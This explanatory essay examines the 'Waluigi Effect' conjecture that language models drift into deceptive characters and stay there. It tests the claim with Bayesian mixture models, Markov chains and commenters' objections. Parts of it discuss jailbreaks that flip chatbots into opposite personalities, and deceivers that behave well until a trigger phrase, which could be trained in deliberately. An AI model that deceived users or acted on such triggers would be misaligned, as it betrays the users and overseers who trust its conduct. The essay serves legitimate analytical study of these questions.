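# The claim that deceptive characters are absorbing states of a language model

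## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies behind ChatGPT and rival chatbots want the models they run on to play one steady character, a polite and honest assistant. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Cleo Nardo, 2023) argues that no such character is steady. The post, published in March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, conjectures that a model playing a well-behaved character will sooner or later switch to playing a character that had only been pretending to behave well, and will then stay that way. Nardo reasons that a pretender can do whatever a good character does, so good behaviour never rules out a pretender, while one bad act is enough to rule out a good character.

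The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where the protagonist Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi, as Steven Byrnes explains in *Waluigi Effect* (2023), a LessWrong wiki entry. Nardo uses "luigi" for a character that is what it appears to be, and "waluigi" for one that is its opposite but behaves like it for a time. Plainer terms for the two are "sincere character" and "deceiver".

### How a model produces text

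A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the longer string, repeating this until the reply is complete.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Engineers run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. The resulting model is good at predicting what people write, including the many false things they write. Nardo notes that even a perfect predictor of internet text would wrongly answer "red" if asked which colour angers a bull.

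Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's replies. A second model learns to predict the scores, and further training makes the first model more likely to give replies with high predicted scores. Nardo expected deceptive characters to persist through this training, which is a separate claim from the one that they are absorbing states.

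A model can take only a limited stretch of recent text into account at once, called its context window. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up of 20 March 2023, uses a window of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. GPT-4, released that month, had 8,192, and some users had access to a version with 32,768, or about 50 pages, according to an OpenAI document that a reader quoted in the comments. In Nardo's scheme, once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, so anything Bob said 3,000 tokens ago has no direct effect on a model with a 2,048-token window.

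### The mixture of characters

Most text comes from people, and knowing who produced a text helps to predict it. For example, the next line of an interview is easier to predict if you know who is answering and whether the interview is real or part of a novel. Simulator theory, the view of language models that Nardo builds on, starts from this observation. It holds that a model continues a text by imitating the process that could have produced it, and that when this process involves people, the imitation contains characters. Nardo leaves open whether the characters "exist" in any serious sense, and the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

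Usually the text so far fits several characters. The assumption that matters is that the model's probabilities are then a weighted average over all of them. Write $w_c$ for the weight of character $c$, and $P_c$ for the probabilities that this character would give to the next piece of text:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_c w_c \, P_c(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The weights add up to one, and they change as the text grows. A character that made the latest text likely gains weight and one that made it unlikely loses weight:

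$$w_c^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_c^{\text{old}} \times P_c(\text{latest text} \mid \text{earlier text})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". After multiplying, one divides every weight by the total so that the weights again add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. Nardo calls the mixture a "superposition" and the weight an "amplitude", which are terms from quantum physics, but the argument uses only ordinary probability. Nardo also says only that a model updates in a "roughly-bayesian way", and finding out how closely real models follow the rule would take evidence beyond the algebra.

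The rule applies even to a single line of prompt. If a prompt describes Alice as smart, honest and helpful, the model's answers in her voice should improve, because people described that way on the internet tend to be right. If a prompt gives Jane an IQ of 9000, she should make more stupid mistakes than Alice. Reliable narrators hardly ever write such a sentence, but writers of bad fiction do, and their geniuses make mistakes whenever the plot requires it. The description therefore makes a competent Jane less likely and a Hollywood genius more likely. Nardo reports no test of this prediction, but it illustrates how a prompt in this scheme makes some characters less plausible than others without ever installing one.

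### Bob and the croissants

Nardo's main example is a prompt for a chatbot that dislikes croissants. In it, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and mocks France. Alice then tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question then becomes Alice's next line, and the model answers as Bob.

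Anyone who read this exchange on the first page of a novel would find it suspicious that Alice tells Bob what he likes. Bob may live under a regime that polices breakfast, secretly love croissants and say what the authorities want to hear, in which case he will probably have joined the rebels by the last chapter. Or the book may be a romantic comedy in which Bob just hates croissants. A model trained on many stories has reason to give weight to both possibilities.

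An example with invented numbers illustrates the update rule. The sincere Bob starts with a weight of 0.9 and the deceiver with 0.1. On any turn, the deceiver has a 5% chance of dropping the act and praising croissants, which is its defection rate. The sincere Bob has a 0.01% chance of praising them. Praising croissants is therefore a revealing act, one that a deceiver may well perform and a sincere character almost never would.

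| Bob's next line | Chance if sincere | Chance if deceiver | New weight of sincere Bob | New weight of deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs croissants down | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Praises croissants | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

If the probability that the character is the deceiver is 10%, one more insult to croissants lowers it to 9.5%, while one compliment raises it to 98%. The chance of a compliment is only about 1 in 200 on any given turn, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of turns.

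### The argument in steps

With the mixture in place, Nardo's argument runs as follows.

1. Some acts are likely for the deceiver and very unlikely for the sincere character, such as declaring a love of croissants or joining a rebellion.
2. The chatbot starts as a mixture of the two. Any act that is likely for the deceiver is therefore somewhat likely for the chatbot.
3. If the chatbot ever performs such an act, the sincere character's weight drops to almost nothing, and for good.
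4. Nothing comparable can happen in the other direction. No act is likely for the sincere character and very unlikely for the deceiver, because the deceiver is imitating the sincere character.
5. So the deceivers are attractor states of the model.
6. The longer the conversation, the surer the collapse into a deceiver, and a single line of dialogue can set it off.

Nardo presents the claim as a "tentative conjecture". The post supports it with a theoretical argument and one set of observations, transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile.

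Step 4 comes with a remark that the lopsidedness is "formally connected" to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the post does not spell the connection out. It is easy enough to supply. The divergence of $Q$ from $P$,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

is the average evidence, in bits, that one observation gives for $P$ over $Q$ when $P$ really is the source. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the answer. With the numbers in the table, a turn written by the deceiver gives on average 0.38 bits of evidence against the sincere Bob, while a turn written by the sincere Bob gives only 0.07 bits against the deceiver. Make the sincere Bob's chance of praising croissants smaller and smaller, and the first figure grows without limit. The second barely moves.

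It doesn't fall to zero, though. Read strictly, step 4 means only that no single good act rules out a deceiver. This is weaker than the claim that good acts are no evidence against one, and the move from step 4 to step 6 is much easier to make if one overlooks the difference.

### Attractor, absorbing state, metastable state

Step 5 uses the word "attractor", while steps 3 and 6 describe something stronger. The difference can be illustrated with a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with chances that depend only on the present state. In this example, a chatbot has two states, good and bad. Each turn, it goes from good to bad with a chance of 0.05, the switch rate, and from bad to good with some other chance, the return rate.

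If the return rate is zero, the bad state is an absorbing state, which the process can enter but never leave. The chatbot then has a 36% chance of still being good after 20 turns and a 0.6% chance after 100. It eventually turns bad at any fixed switch rate above zero, however small.

If the return rate is raised to 0.001, the chatbot leaves the bad state after 1,000 turns on average. A state that a process leaves only after a very long time is called metastable. A user who gives up after 50 turns usually can't tell it from an absorbing state.

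An attractor is a set of states that a process tends to move towards and stay near. With these numbers, the bad state is an attractor, since the chatbot spends about 98% of its time there in the long run. If the switch rate were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, a visit to the bad state would last as long as before, but the chatbot would spend only about 9% of its time there. The bad state would still be metastable but would no longer be much of an attractor. Many people use the word more loosely. For example, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* applies it to the themes and loops that different models' conversations settle into.

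A real model is a Markov chain if its state is the entire contents of the context window, which is how Nardo's *Remarks* treats it. GPT-3 then has roughly $10^{9628}$ states. One of them is a full window of 2,048 zeros. The model almost certainly adds another zero, the oldest zero drops out, and the state is unchanged. Nardo extends the idea of an absorbing state to an absorbing class, a set of states that the process is unlikely to leave once it has entered, even though it keeps moving among them. A deceiver who has dropped the act would correspond to such a class, since he can keep saying new things indefinitely without going back to the sincere character.

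An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave, not merely one it is unlikely to leave. Commenting on the *Remarks*, Tomek Korbak observed that a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so strictly absorbing states do not exist and a deceiver can always switch back. Nardo answered that they do exist at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. Korbak's point holds for chatbots that run with some randomness, as they often do.

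Nardo also came to question the word "attractor", writing in the comments under the original post that it was perhaps "the wrong technical word". Nardo wanted to convey that the sincere character's weight grows slowly and can shrink again, whereas the deceiver's can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there. A reader suggested stable and unstable equilibria. Later in the thread, after granting some of the mathematical objections, Nardo settled on "approximately-absorbing classes" and added that the collapse was not inevitable after all, because a model can fall into other traps first, such as repeating one word for ever.

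### A different claim under the same name

Most people use "the Waluigi effect" to mean something other than this conjecture. By Nardo's definition, the effect is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Byrnes describes it as how easily a prompt can flip a chatbot into an opposite personality, and counts most "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to break its maker's rules) as examples.

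Nardo gives several reasons for expecting the effect. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had users who talked about them. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then takes only a little more. Writers also give their heroes matching villains. Someone who knows the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can more or less deduce what Cruella de Vil is like.

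If these reasons are good, they explain why a deceiver would have some weight at the start. They explain little about how that weight changes over the next hundred turns, which is the subject of the conjecture. A post of September 2023 separated the effect from the conjecture, which it called the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". Either could be true without the other. A chatbot might be easy to flip with a clever prompt but return to politeness two turns later, which would confirm the effect and count against the conjecture. Another might be very hard to flip and then never recover. A successful jailbreak is therefore poor evidence of collapse unless somebody continued the conversation afterwards.

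Testing the conjecture means answering three questions. The first is how much a long run of good acts lowers the weight of a hidden deceiver, since step 6 holds only if the risk per turn stays high enough for long enough. The second is whether a bad act counts as strongly against the sincere character as it does in step 3, given that decent characters sometimes lie, lose their temper or play a part. The third is whether a model that has turned bad stays bad, and for how many turns.

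## What good behaviour shows about a hidden deceiver

Nardo's sixth step, that a longer conversation makes collapse more certain, holds only if the risk of collapse on each turn doesn't fall as the chatbot behaves well. Leo Gao objected in the comments under the post that the risk does fall, because every good turn slightly lowers the deceiver's weight and with it the chance of a bad turn next time. A chatbot can therefore run some risk on every turn forever and still have a fair chance of never collapsing. Gao added that collapse would be certain only if the sincere character started with a weight of zero, which assumes the conclusion.

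The two-state chatbot described earlier eventually turns bad only because its switch rate stays at 0.05 on every turn. In a mixture, leaving aside the sincere character's rare slips, the risk on any turn is the deceiver's weight times his defection rate. The defection rate may be constant, but the weight changes over the conversation.

### An example with two letters

Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, agreed with Gao and gave a simple example. The sincere character always outputs the letter A, while the deceiver outputs A or B with equal chance. Each character starts with a weight of one half, and the model remembers the whole conversation (forgetting changes the result). Each A doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character. After ten A's in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the deceiver's weight is 1/1025.

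| Turn | Deceiver's weight if no B so far | Chance of a B on this turn | Chance of at least one B by now | The same chance if the risk stayed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 1/5 | 10% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 1/17 | 2.9% | 48.4% | 76.3% |
| 11 | 1/1025 | 0.05% | 49.98% | 95.8% |

The last column shows step 6's prediction, which approaches 100%. The column before it levels off at 50%, the deceiver's starting weight.

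A program could draw one character at the start, according to the starting weights, and let that character write the entire conversation. This program would give every possible conversation the same probability as a model that mixes the characters and reweights them turn by turn. In half of the program's conversations, the character is sincere and never writes a B. In the other half, the character tosses a coin each turn to decide whether to write a B, and eventually writes one.

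For a deceiver with defection rate $h$, facing a sincere character who never performs the revealing act, the rule is

$$\text{odds on the deceiver after } n \text{ good turns} = (1-h)^n \times \text{starting odds}.$$

Bob the croissant-hater started with a 10% chance of being a deceiver who has a 5% chance of defecting each turn. After he insults croissants for twenty turns, the chance that he is a deceiver falls to 3.8%, and after a hundred turns it falls to 0.07%. A deceiver who defects less often takes longer to rule out. If the chance of defecting is 0.1% each turn, the odds that he is a deceiver take 693 turns to halve.

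A deceiver who rarely reveals himself is harder to rule out, but he is also less likely to act on any given turn. The factor $(1-h)^n$ is the chance that he gets through $n$ turns without a revealing act, so his odds halve over the number of turns in which he would have had a 50% chance of revealing himself. If his chance of a revealing act is 5% each turn, the chance that his first comes on the hundredth turn is 0.03%, because he has almost certainly performed one already. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.09%, because he hardly ever acts. The chance is highest at a rate of 1%, where it is still only 0.37%, before multiplying by the deceiver's starting weight.

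### Slow evidence and instant evidence

Hebbar's example gives the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Nardo connected to step 4, in its most extreme form:

$$D(\text{sincere}\,\|\,\text{deceiver}) = 1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

$$D(\text{deceiver}\,\|\,\text{sincere}) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{0} = \infty$$

A single B is infinite evidence against the sincere character, because that character never writes one. Each A is one bit of evidence for the sincere character, so good behaviour does count against a hidden deceiver, but only gradually.

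Step 4, the claim that no behaviour is likely for the sincere character and very unlikely for the deceiver, is true of single letters but not of ten A's in a row. The sincere character is certain to produce that sequence, while the deceiver has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Nardo derives the asymmetry from one line at a time, then draws a conclusion about conversations of any length.

Each good turn gives $-\log_2(1-h)$ bits of evidence against a hidden deceiver who defects with probability $h$ per turn. The amount shrinks as $h$ falls, but it is zero only if the deceiver never defects.

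### Why the expected weight stays where it started

Nardo's own follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, contains the general form of Gao's objection. According to the post, if a model follows the mixture rule exactly and has unlimited memory, the expected change in each character's weight is zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

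The proof takes one line. Let the deceiver's weight be $w$. With a chance of $1-wh$ the next turn is good and his weight falls, and with a chance of $wh$ it is bad and his weight goes to one. The average is

$$(1-wh)\cdot\frac{w(1-h)}{1-wh} \;+\; wh\cdot 1 \;=\; w(1-h) + wh \;=\; w.$$

In Bob's case, the deceiver's weight will probably fall from 10% to 9.5%, but it has a small chance of jumping to 98%. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel. Nardo is right that only the deceiver's weight can jump like this, but the jumps are too rare to raise its average.

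If a model remembers everything and writes all of the text itself, a deceiver whose weight starts at 10% has an expected weight of 10% throughout the conversation. If every conversation ended with only the deceiver left, that expected weight would have to rise to 100%. Collapse therefore cannot be certain, and steps 2 and 6 of Nardo's argument contradict each other for such a model.

The same reasoning puts a number on the risk. Take a deceiver who starts at 1%, and stop each conversation when his weight first reaches 50%, if it ever does. His average weight is still 1%. If more than 2% of the conversations reached the halfway mark, those alone would push the average above 1%, so at most 2% can. In general, for a starting weight $w_0$ and any level $c$,

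$$P(\text{weight ever reaches } c) \;\le\; \frac{w_0}{c}.$$

Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939. It implies that a deceiver that starts with 1% of the weight has at most a 1.1% chance of ever reaching 90%. The bound holds for any number of turns and any strategy the deceiver uses, and it also applies to the combined weight of a thousand different deceivers. It assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule, and experiments are needed to show whether real models do so closely enough. Nardo also expected a finite context window to shift the average somewhat towards the deceiver.

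### When somebody else writes half of the text

The guarantee also requires the next line to be drawn from the same probabilities that the model uses to update, which is why the weights balance on average. Ordinary chatbot use breaks this condition all the time. *Remarks* warns against confusing the model's probabilities about what sort of process is producing the text with an observer's probabilities about what the running chatbot will do. The two can differ, and there is good reason to expect that when a user writes every other line.

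Suppose the user writes Alice's lines in the croissant story. Alice bolts the door, whispers that the police have gone, and takes something warm out of a paper bag. If each of these lines is three times as likely in a story with a secret croissant-lover as in one without, a deceiver who starts with a weight of 1% reaches 21% after three such lines and 71% after five, before Bob has said anything. The bound allowed at most a 2% chance of reaching even 50%, but the weight passes 50% every time the user writes five such lines.

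*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a mixture of the same kind, with a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and defines their weights before any prompt is given. This is a sensible definition, but a small initial weight on the ill-behaved component offers little reassurance if the user writes the prompt to bring that component out. Ville's bound still applies to whatever the model writes next, but it starts again from the component's weight after the user's last line.

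Suppose the user finds a question that would make any deceiver confess immediately, but that people are equally likely to put to a sincere Bob. Asking it doesn't change the characters' weights. The deceiver's weight is 1%, so the chatbot has a 1% chance of confessing, and if it doesn't confess, the deceiver is ruled out. To raise the chance of a confession above 1%, the user has to write text that fits the deceiver's story better than the sincere character's, as Alice's lines do.

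Sampling settings can also break the guarantee, sometimes in the chatbot's favour. At temperature zero, Hebbar's model always picks the likelier letter. A has a probability of 75% on the first turn and a higher one on every later turn, so the model always writes A. The deceiver's chance of appearing falls from one half to zero, although the model itself is unchanged.

### Deceivers who wait for a signal

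Nardo replied in the thread that Gao and Hebbar were probably right about the maths, and that the conjecture did not cover every possible blend of the two characters. But Nardo thought Hebbar's deceiver was the wrong kind to worry about, because pretraining, and certainly RLHF, would already have eliminated any character who misbehaves half the time. The remaining deceivers would behave perfectly until a particular phrase came up, and the phrase would be different for each of them.

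At least for pretraining, this reply relies on Gao's principle, because well-behaved text can reduce the weight of a character who misbehaves half of the time only if good behaviour is evidence against him. Still, the objection does not cover the deceivers that the reply describes. Until the phrase comes up, their defection rate is zero, so the factor $(1-h)^n$ is one and even a thousand good turns do not change their odds.

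They also do no harm in those thousand turns, because the evidence against a deceiver and the danger from him both depend on $h$. The danger depends on whether the phrase turns up, and a long conversation adds to it only by giving the phrase more chances to appear. This is a much weaker claim than step 6 makes. The other half of Nardo's warning, that a single line of dialogue can be enough, still holds. A developer, or somebody tampering with the training data, could also deliberately train such a trigger into a model.

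Suppose a thousand deceivers share a weight of 1% equally, each with its own trigger phrase. When one of the phrases comes up by chance, the chatbot turns with probability 1 in 100,000. If it doesn't turn, that deceiver drops out of the mixture and the others keep almost exactly the weight they had. A user who tried all thousand phrases would have a 1% chance of setting one off, the same as the deceivers' combined starting weight.

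Good behaviour is therefore evidence against this kind of deceiver only to the extent that it was observed in varied situations. A thousand polite answers about breakfast are almost no evidence of what Bob will do when he hears that the revolution has begun.

The calculation assumes that the phrase is no more likely in a story with a deceiver than in one without, which could be too optimistic. Novelists rarely put a password into a scene unless somebody is going to react to it. A line that sounds like a password would raise the weight of every deceiver who might be listening for one, and would also prompt them to act.

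A realistic mixture would presumably contain both impatient and patient deceivers. Another commenter guessed that the sincere character's weight might climb from 0.5 and level off at around 0.8, because fresh evidence of sincerity gets harder to find. This would happen if the other half of the weight consisted of 0.375 for deceivers who slip now and then and 0.125 for deceivers who wait. Good behaviour would eventually remove the first group, leaving the sincere character with 0.5 of the remaining 0.625, or 0.8, and more of the same behaviour would not change that share.

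### Clues before the twist

Deceivers in fiction are seldom that disciplined. A commenter, kibber, pointed out that in most stories with a twist, the author leaves at least some subtle clues. If the model has learned this habit, a line without a clue is evidence against a deceiver even when he is not close to revealing himself, so some lines of dialogue lower the risk of collapse instead of adding to it.

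Suppose a deceiver waiting for his trigger phrase overdoes his insults more often than a sincere Bob would. A sincere Bob insults croissants in an ordinary way on 98% of turns and overdoes it on the other 2%, for example by swearing he has never touched one. The deceiver overdoes it on 10% of turns. Twenty ordinary insults then cut the odds that Bob is a deceiver to less than a fifth of their earlier value, even though the trigger has not appeared and Bob has never praised croissants. If Bob is sincere, the evidence in his favour averages 0.074 bits per turn, about the same as when the alternative is a deceiver who defects openly on 5% of turns.

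The example also shows that Gao's rule has exceptions. Bob is still criticising croissants when he swears on his mother's grave, so this turn is good behaviour by any ordinary standard, but it multiplies the odds that he is the deceiver by five.

Leike and Hutter, in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, prove that something similar happens in a much more general setting. Nicod's criterion is the principle that seeing a black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that mixes all computable hypotheses. Seeing a black raven can lower Solomonoff induction's confidence that all ravens are black. For any computable sequence of observations that fits the hypothesis, this happens infinitely often under one version of the method, but only finitely often under the "normalized" version. They conclude that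 Nicod's criterion is at fault, not Solomonoff induction.

On average, the lines that a sincere character writes cannot count as evidence for the deceiver, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative.

It is hard to say how much kibber's clues help in practice. Readers often recognise a clue only when they reach the twist and look back. A good text predictor might do better, since it was trained on many stories along with their endings, but a model that misses the clues can't use their absence as evidence against a hidden deceiver.

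### Does the mixture contain a character who stays good for ever?

TekhneMakre, also commenting on the post, questioned Gao and Hebbar's assumption that a character who behaves well for all time should get some weight in their calculations. A language model only computes probabilities for the next token, given the text so far, and these need not come from a list of characters with permanently fixed habits. One can describe behaviour by putting weights on complete courses of conduct, or by a rule that gives the next act from the history. An assumption that looks harmless in one description, such as that nothing has a probability of zero, may fail in the other.

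For example, a model could have a 1% chance of a bad turn after any history. The chance of an unbroken good record is then 37% after 100 turns, 0.004% after 1,000, and zero in the limit. Step 6 is correct for this model, because good behaviour for ever has a probability of zero even though each good turn has a probability of 99%.

There are cases in between, where good behaviour is strong evidence and collapse is certain all the same. Suppose no character in the mixture is strictly sincere, and their defection rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of $n$ good turns in a row is then

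$$\int_0^1 (1-h)^n\,dh = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The risk of bad behaviour on the first turn is 50%. After 100 good turns, the risk on the next turn is 1 in 102, and the chatbot has an even chance of managing another 100 good turns. This record justifies some trust. But the chance that the first $n$ turns are all good is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the chatbot fails eventually. Gao's exception applies here because the strictly sincere character has zero weight.

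Whether the chatbot has any chance of never turning depends on how fast the risk falls. It has some chance exactly when the risks on successive turns, each computed assuming all has gone well so far, add up to a finite total. Hebbar's risks roughly halve every turn, so their total is finite. Risks that fall only like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a total that grows without limit.

*Remarks* acknowledges the related difficulty that a model's probabilities don't determine a unique set of characters. Nardo's example is a prompt in which Alice tosses a coin 100 times. If the model gives two particular sequences a much higher probability than the rest, one can describe it as a mixture of a fair coin and two biased ones, as one odd coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, or as an enormous number of coins that each produce one fixed sequence. All three descriptions give the same predictions.

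The same goes for Bob, who may be a mixture of a sincere man and a deceiver or just one moody man. Ville's bound is true under either description. But the moody man has a weight of 100% from the start, so the bound only shows that he turns on croissant-haters in at most 100% of conversations. It is informative only when there is a separate reason to think that the characters who might turn have little weight. The fact that a model has an ill-behaved component also means little. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* observes that splitting any distribution in two gives one part that behaves at least as well as the whole and one that behaves at least as badly, because the whole is an average of the two.

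In a conversation of 50 or 100 turns, whether the risk of collapse falls as the good record grows matters much more than whether collapse is certain in the limit. One can measure whether the risk falls without settling what the characters are, by letting a model write long conversations on its own and comparing how often the next turn is bad after 10 good turns in a row and after 100. Hebbar's example predicts a steep fall, the evenly spread defection rates predict a gentler one, and a fixed switch rate predicts no fall.

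## What one bad act shows about the sincere character

In step 3 of the argument, Nardo claims that a revealing act permanently cuts the sincere character's weight to almost nothing. But even a weight of one in a million can recover. The update rule only multiplies weights, so only a weight of exactly zero must stay there however well the chatbot behaves afterwards.

In Hebbar's two-letter example, the sincere character has zero probability of writing a B. Statisticians advise assigning zero probability only to what is logically impossible, a principle called Cromwell's rule. Human writing gives little reason to break this rule when modeling characters, since even people who hate croissants occasionally say something nice about one.

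### The odds after a bad act

If a sincere character performs the act with probability $q$ per turn and a deceiver performs it with probability $d$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds on sincere after the act} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{q}{d}.$$

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the sincere character, and the deceiver performs a certain bad act on 20% of turns. If sincere characters perform it on 1% of turns, seeing it once lowers the odds to 4.95 to 1, and the sincere character still has 83% of the probability. If they perform it on only 0.01% of turns, the odds fall to about 1 to 20, and the sincere character has about 5%.

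Good turns then raise the odds on the sincere character again. As long as the deceiver keeps misbehaving on 20% of turns, each good turn multiplies those odds by $(1-q)/(1-d)$, or about 1.25.

| Sincere character's chance of the act | Sincere weight just after it | Good turns until the odds are even | Good turns until they are back to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83% | none needed | 15 |
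| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 4 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.7% | 14 | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 35 | 55 |
| 0 | 0% | never | never |

If the bad act is a hundred times rarer among sincere characters, recovery takes only about 20 more turns, because each good turn multiplies the odds of sincerity by the same factor. The recovery time also depends on what a deceiver does after he stops pretending. If he then misbehaves on 90% of turns, two good turns bring the 1-in-10,000 case back to even odds. If he immediately resumes pretending and never slips again, good turns are no evidence that the character is sincere.

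However, the chatbot has to write these good turns itself, and just after the bad act it is probably playing the deceiver. In the 1-in-10,000 case, it has only a 9% chance of writing 14 good turns in a row. About half of that chance comes from the sincere character and half from a deceiver who happens to behave for 14 turns. A character's expected weight doesn't change while the model writes all of the text, so the sincere character's stays at 4.7% unless the user's lines raise it.

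A mixture can therefore recover from a bad act, but it seldom will if a sincere character really was that unlikely to commit it. So the dispute should be about the value of $q$.

### How a sincere character comes to look bad

Bob might accidentally leave out the word "not" and praise croissants. He might be joking, speaking under threat, or working undercover among people who love croissants. He might also sincerely change his mind after eating a good croissant, and change it back after a bad one. The chance $q$ is the total over all of these cases.

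Sarcasm is enough to explain "Oh, I simply adore croissants", but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a long, calm confession that Bob has been lying to Alice since the first page. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the user requested. If the user asks Bob to play a Parisian baker in a sketch, the sincere Bob and the deceiver will both praise croissants, so $q/d$ is close to one and the odds hardly change. Similarly, an assistant that writes a villain's speech on request has given almost no evidence of being a villain.

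The chance $q$ is also an average over many possible sincere Bobs. Suppose that 99 out of 100 of them would never praise a croissant, and the other is a joker who does so on 1% of turns. The average is 1 in 10,000, so the first compliment cuts the sincere weight to 4.7%, as in the table. But all of this weight now belongs to the joker. The first compliment divided the odds on the sincere Bobs as a group by 2,000, but a second divides the joker's odds by only 20. Bad acts after the first are therefore weaker evidence against sincerity than $q$ implies. If the chatbot does recover, it will be as the joker, who praises croissants about once in every hundred turns.

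### Double agents

Zachary Witten objected in the comments under Nardo's post that some good characters pretend to be bad. An undercover policeman can do whatever a gangster does, just as a deceiver can do whatever a sincere character does. If the mixture contains such characters, a single bad act no longer rules out every good character.

Nardo replied that these double agents are rare, and that they are deceptive themselves.

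If double agents are rare, their weight is small but not zero. Suppose the deceiver starts with 1% of the weight and a double agent with 0.01%, and both praise croissants on 20% of turns. The rest of the weight belongs to a sincere Bob who never praises them. After one compliment, the deceiver has 99% of the weight and the double agent has 1%. Further compliments don't change these shares, because both characters are equally likely to make them. However long the bad behaviour lasts, there is still a 1% chance that it comes from a character who may behave well again. The deceiver's state is then not strictly absorbing, but the double agent can restore good behaviour in only about one conversation in a hundred. Nardo's reply therefore supports the claim that chatbots rarely recover, but not that they can't.

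The conjecture is that bad behaviour is permanent, so a double agent who goes back to behaving well is a counterexample, even though he is deceptive. An undercover policeman lies to the gang all day, so he is not a sincere character. A user who wants an honest chatbot therefore has little reason to be pleased when an apparent villain turns out to be a policeman.

### Heroes who fall and come back

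Ulisse Mini, another commenter, claimed that stories where a character turns from good to bad and back are rarer than stories that expose a villain. Others replied by naming redemption plots. In one familiar redemption plot, Anakin Skywalker of the *Star Wars* films starts as a decent boy, becomes Darth Vader, and dies saving his son.

Examples like this prove that such plots exist, which is consistent with Mini's claim that they are rarer. The weights in the mixture depend on how often an apparently good character who does something bad behaves well afterwards, across all the texts in which this happens. If exposed villains outnumber returning heroes by 19 to 1, the returning heroes get 5% of the weight. One commenter in the thread guesses this ratio, putting the deceiver at 0.95 after a single bad line because the trope is so common. A weight of 5% makes recovery uncommon, but it is well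 above zero and about what the sincere character kept in the 1-in-10,000 case.

A fair count would also include villains who repent. A villain who drops his disguise and later reforms can produce much the same sequence of good and bad acts as a hero who lapses and recovers. Step 3 concerns only the hero, since it is about the sincere character's weight. But bad behaviour is permanent only if villains don't reform either, and in fiction they sometimes do.

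Nobody in the thread offered a count to test Mini's claim, and there seems to be no published one. *ArcANE* (2026), which asks whether role-playing language models stay in character at the right time, has a scheme for labelling how characters change over a novel. A "positive" arc leads from a flawed position towards a wiser one, and a "negative" arc deepens a flaw. In a "flat" arc the character stays much the same, and in a "disillusionment" arc he loses a positive belief without gaining another. Even a complete tally of these labels might not settle the question, because a hero who falls and recovers and a villain who is exposed could both count as flat. The hero ends up where he started, and the villain's exposure may change only what the reader knows about him.

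TV Tropes, a wiki where fans list examples of tens of thousands of plot devices, is another possible starting point, but fans list the examples they remember, so the lists are weak evidence of how common a plot is. Novels and films may also be the wrong texts to count, because a conversation with a chatbot looks more like an interview or a forum thread. In those, somebody may be rude in one message and apologise in the next without anyone suspecting a hidden identity.

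### How telling people find immoral acts

Psychologists have studied a similar asymmetry in how people judge each other. In their experiments, whether people treated one bad act as decisive depended a great deal on the act. The participants were human, so the results don't show that a language model weighs acts the same way.

In 1979, Reeder and Brewer proposed that people assume each trait allows a certain range of behaviour. They expect a very dishonest person to act honestly when it suits him, but a very honest person to do so nearly all the time. A dishonest act therefore helps them tell the two apart more than an honest act, which fits both. This is close to Nardo's steps 3 and 4, applied to human beings.

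*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) reviews the experiments that followed. Reeder and his collaborators asked participants how people with various traits would try to act if rewarded for it. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. In effect, they agreed with Nardo that double agents are rare. In a 1987 study, Skowronski and Carlston asked how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to act out of character, and the answers broadly fitted Reeder and Brewer's pattern. Trafimow and Schneider found that most people would call somebody dishonest after a single dishonest act.

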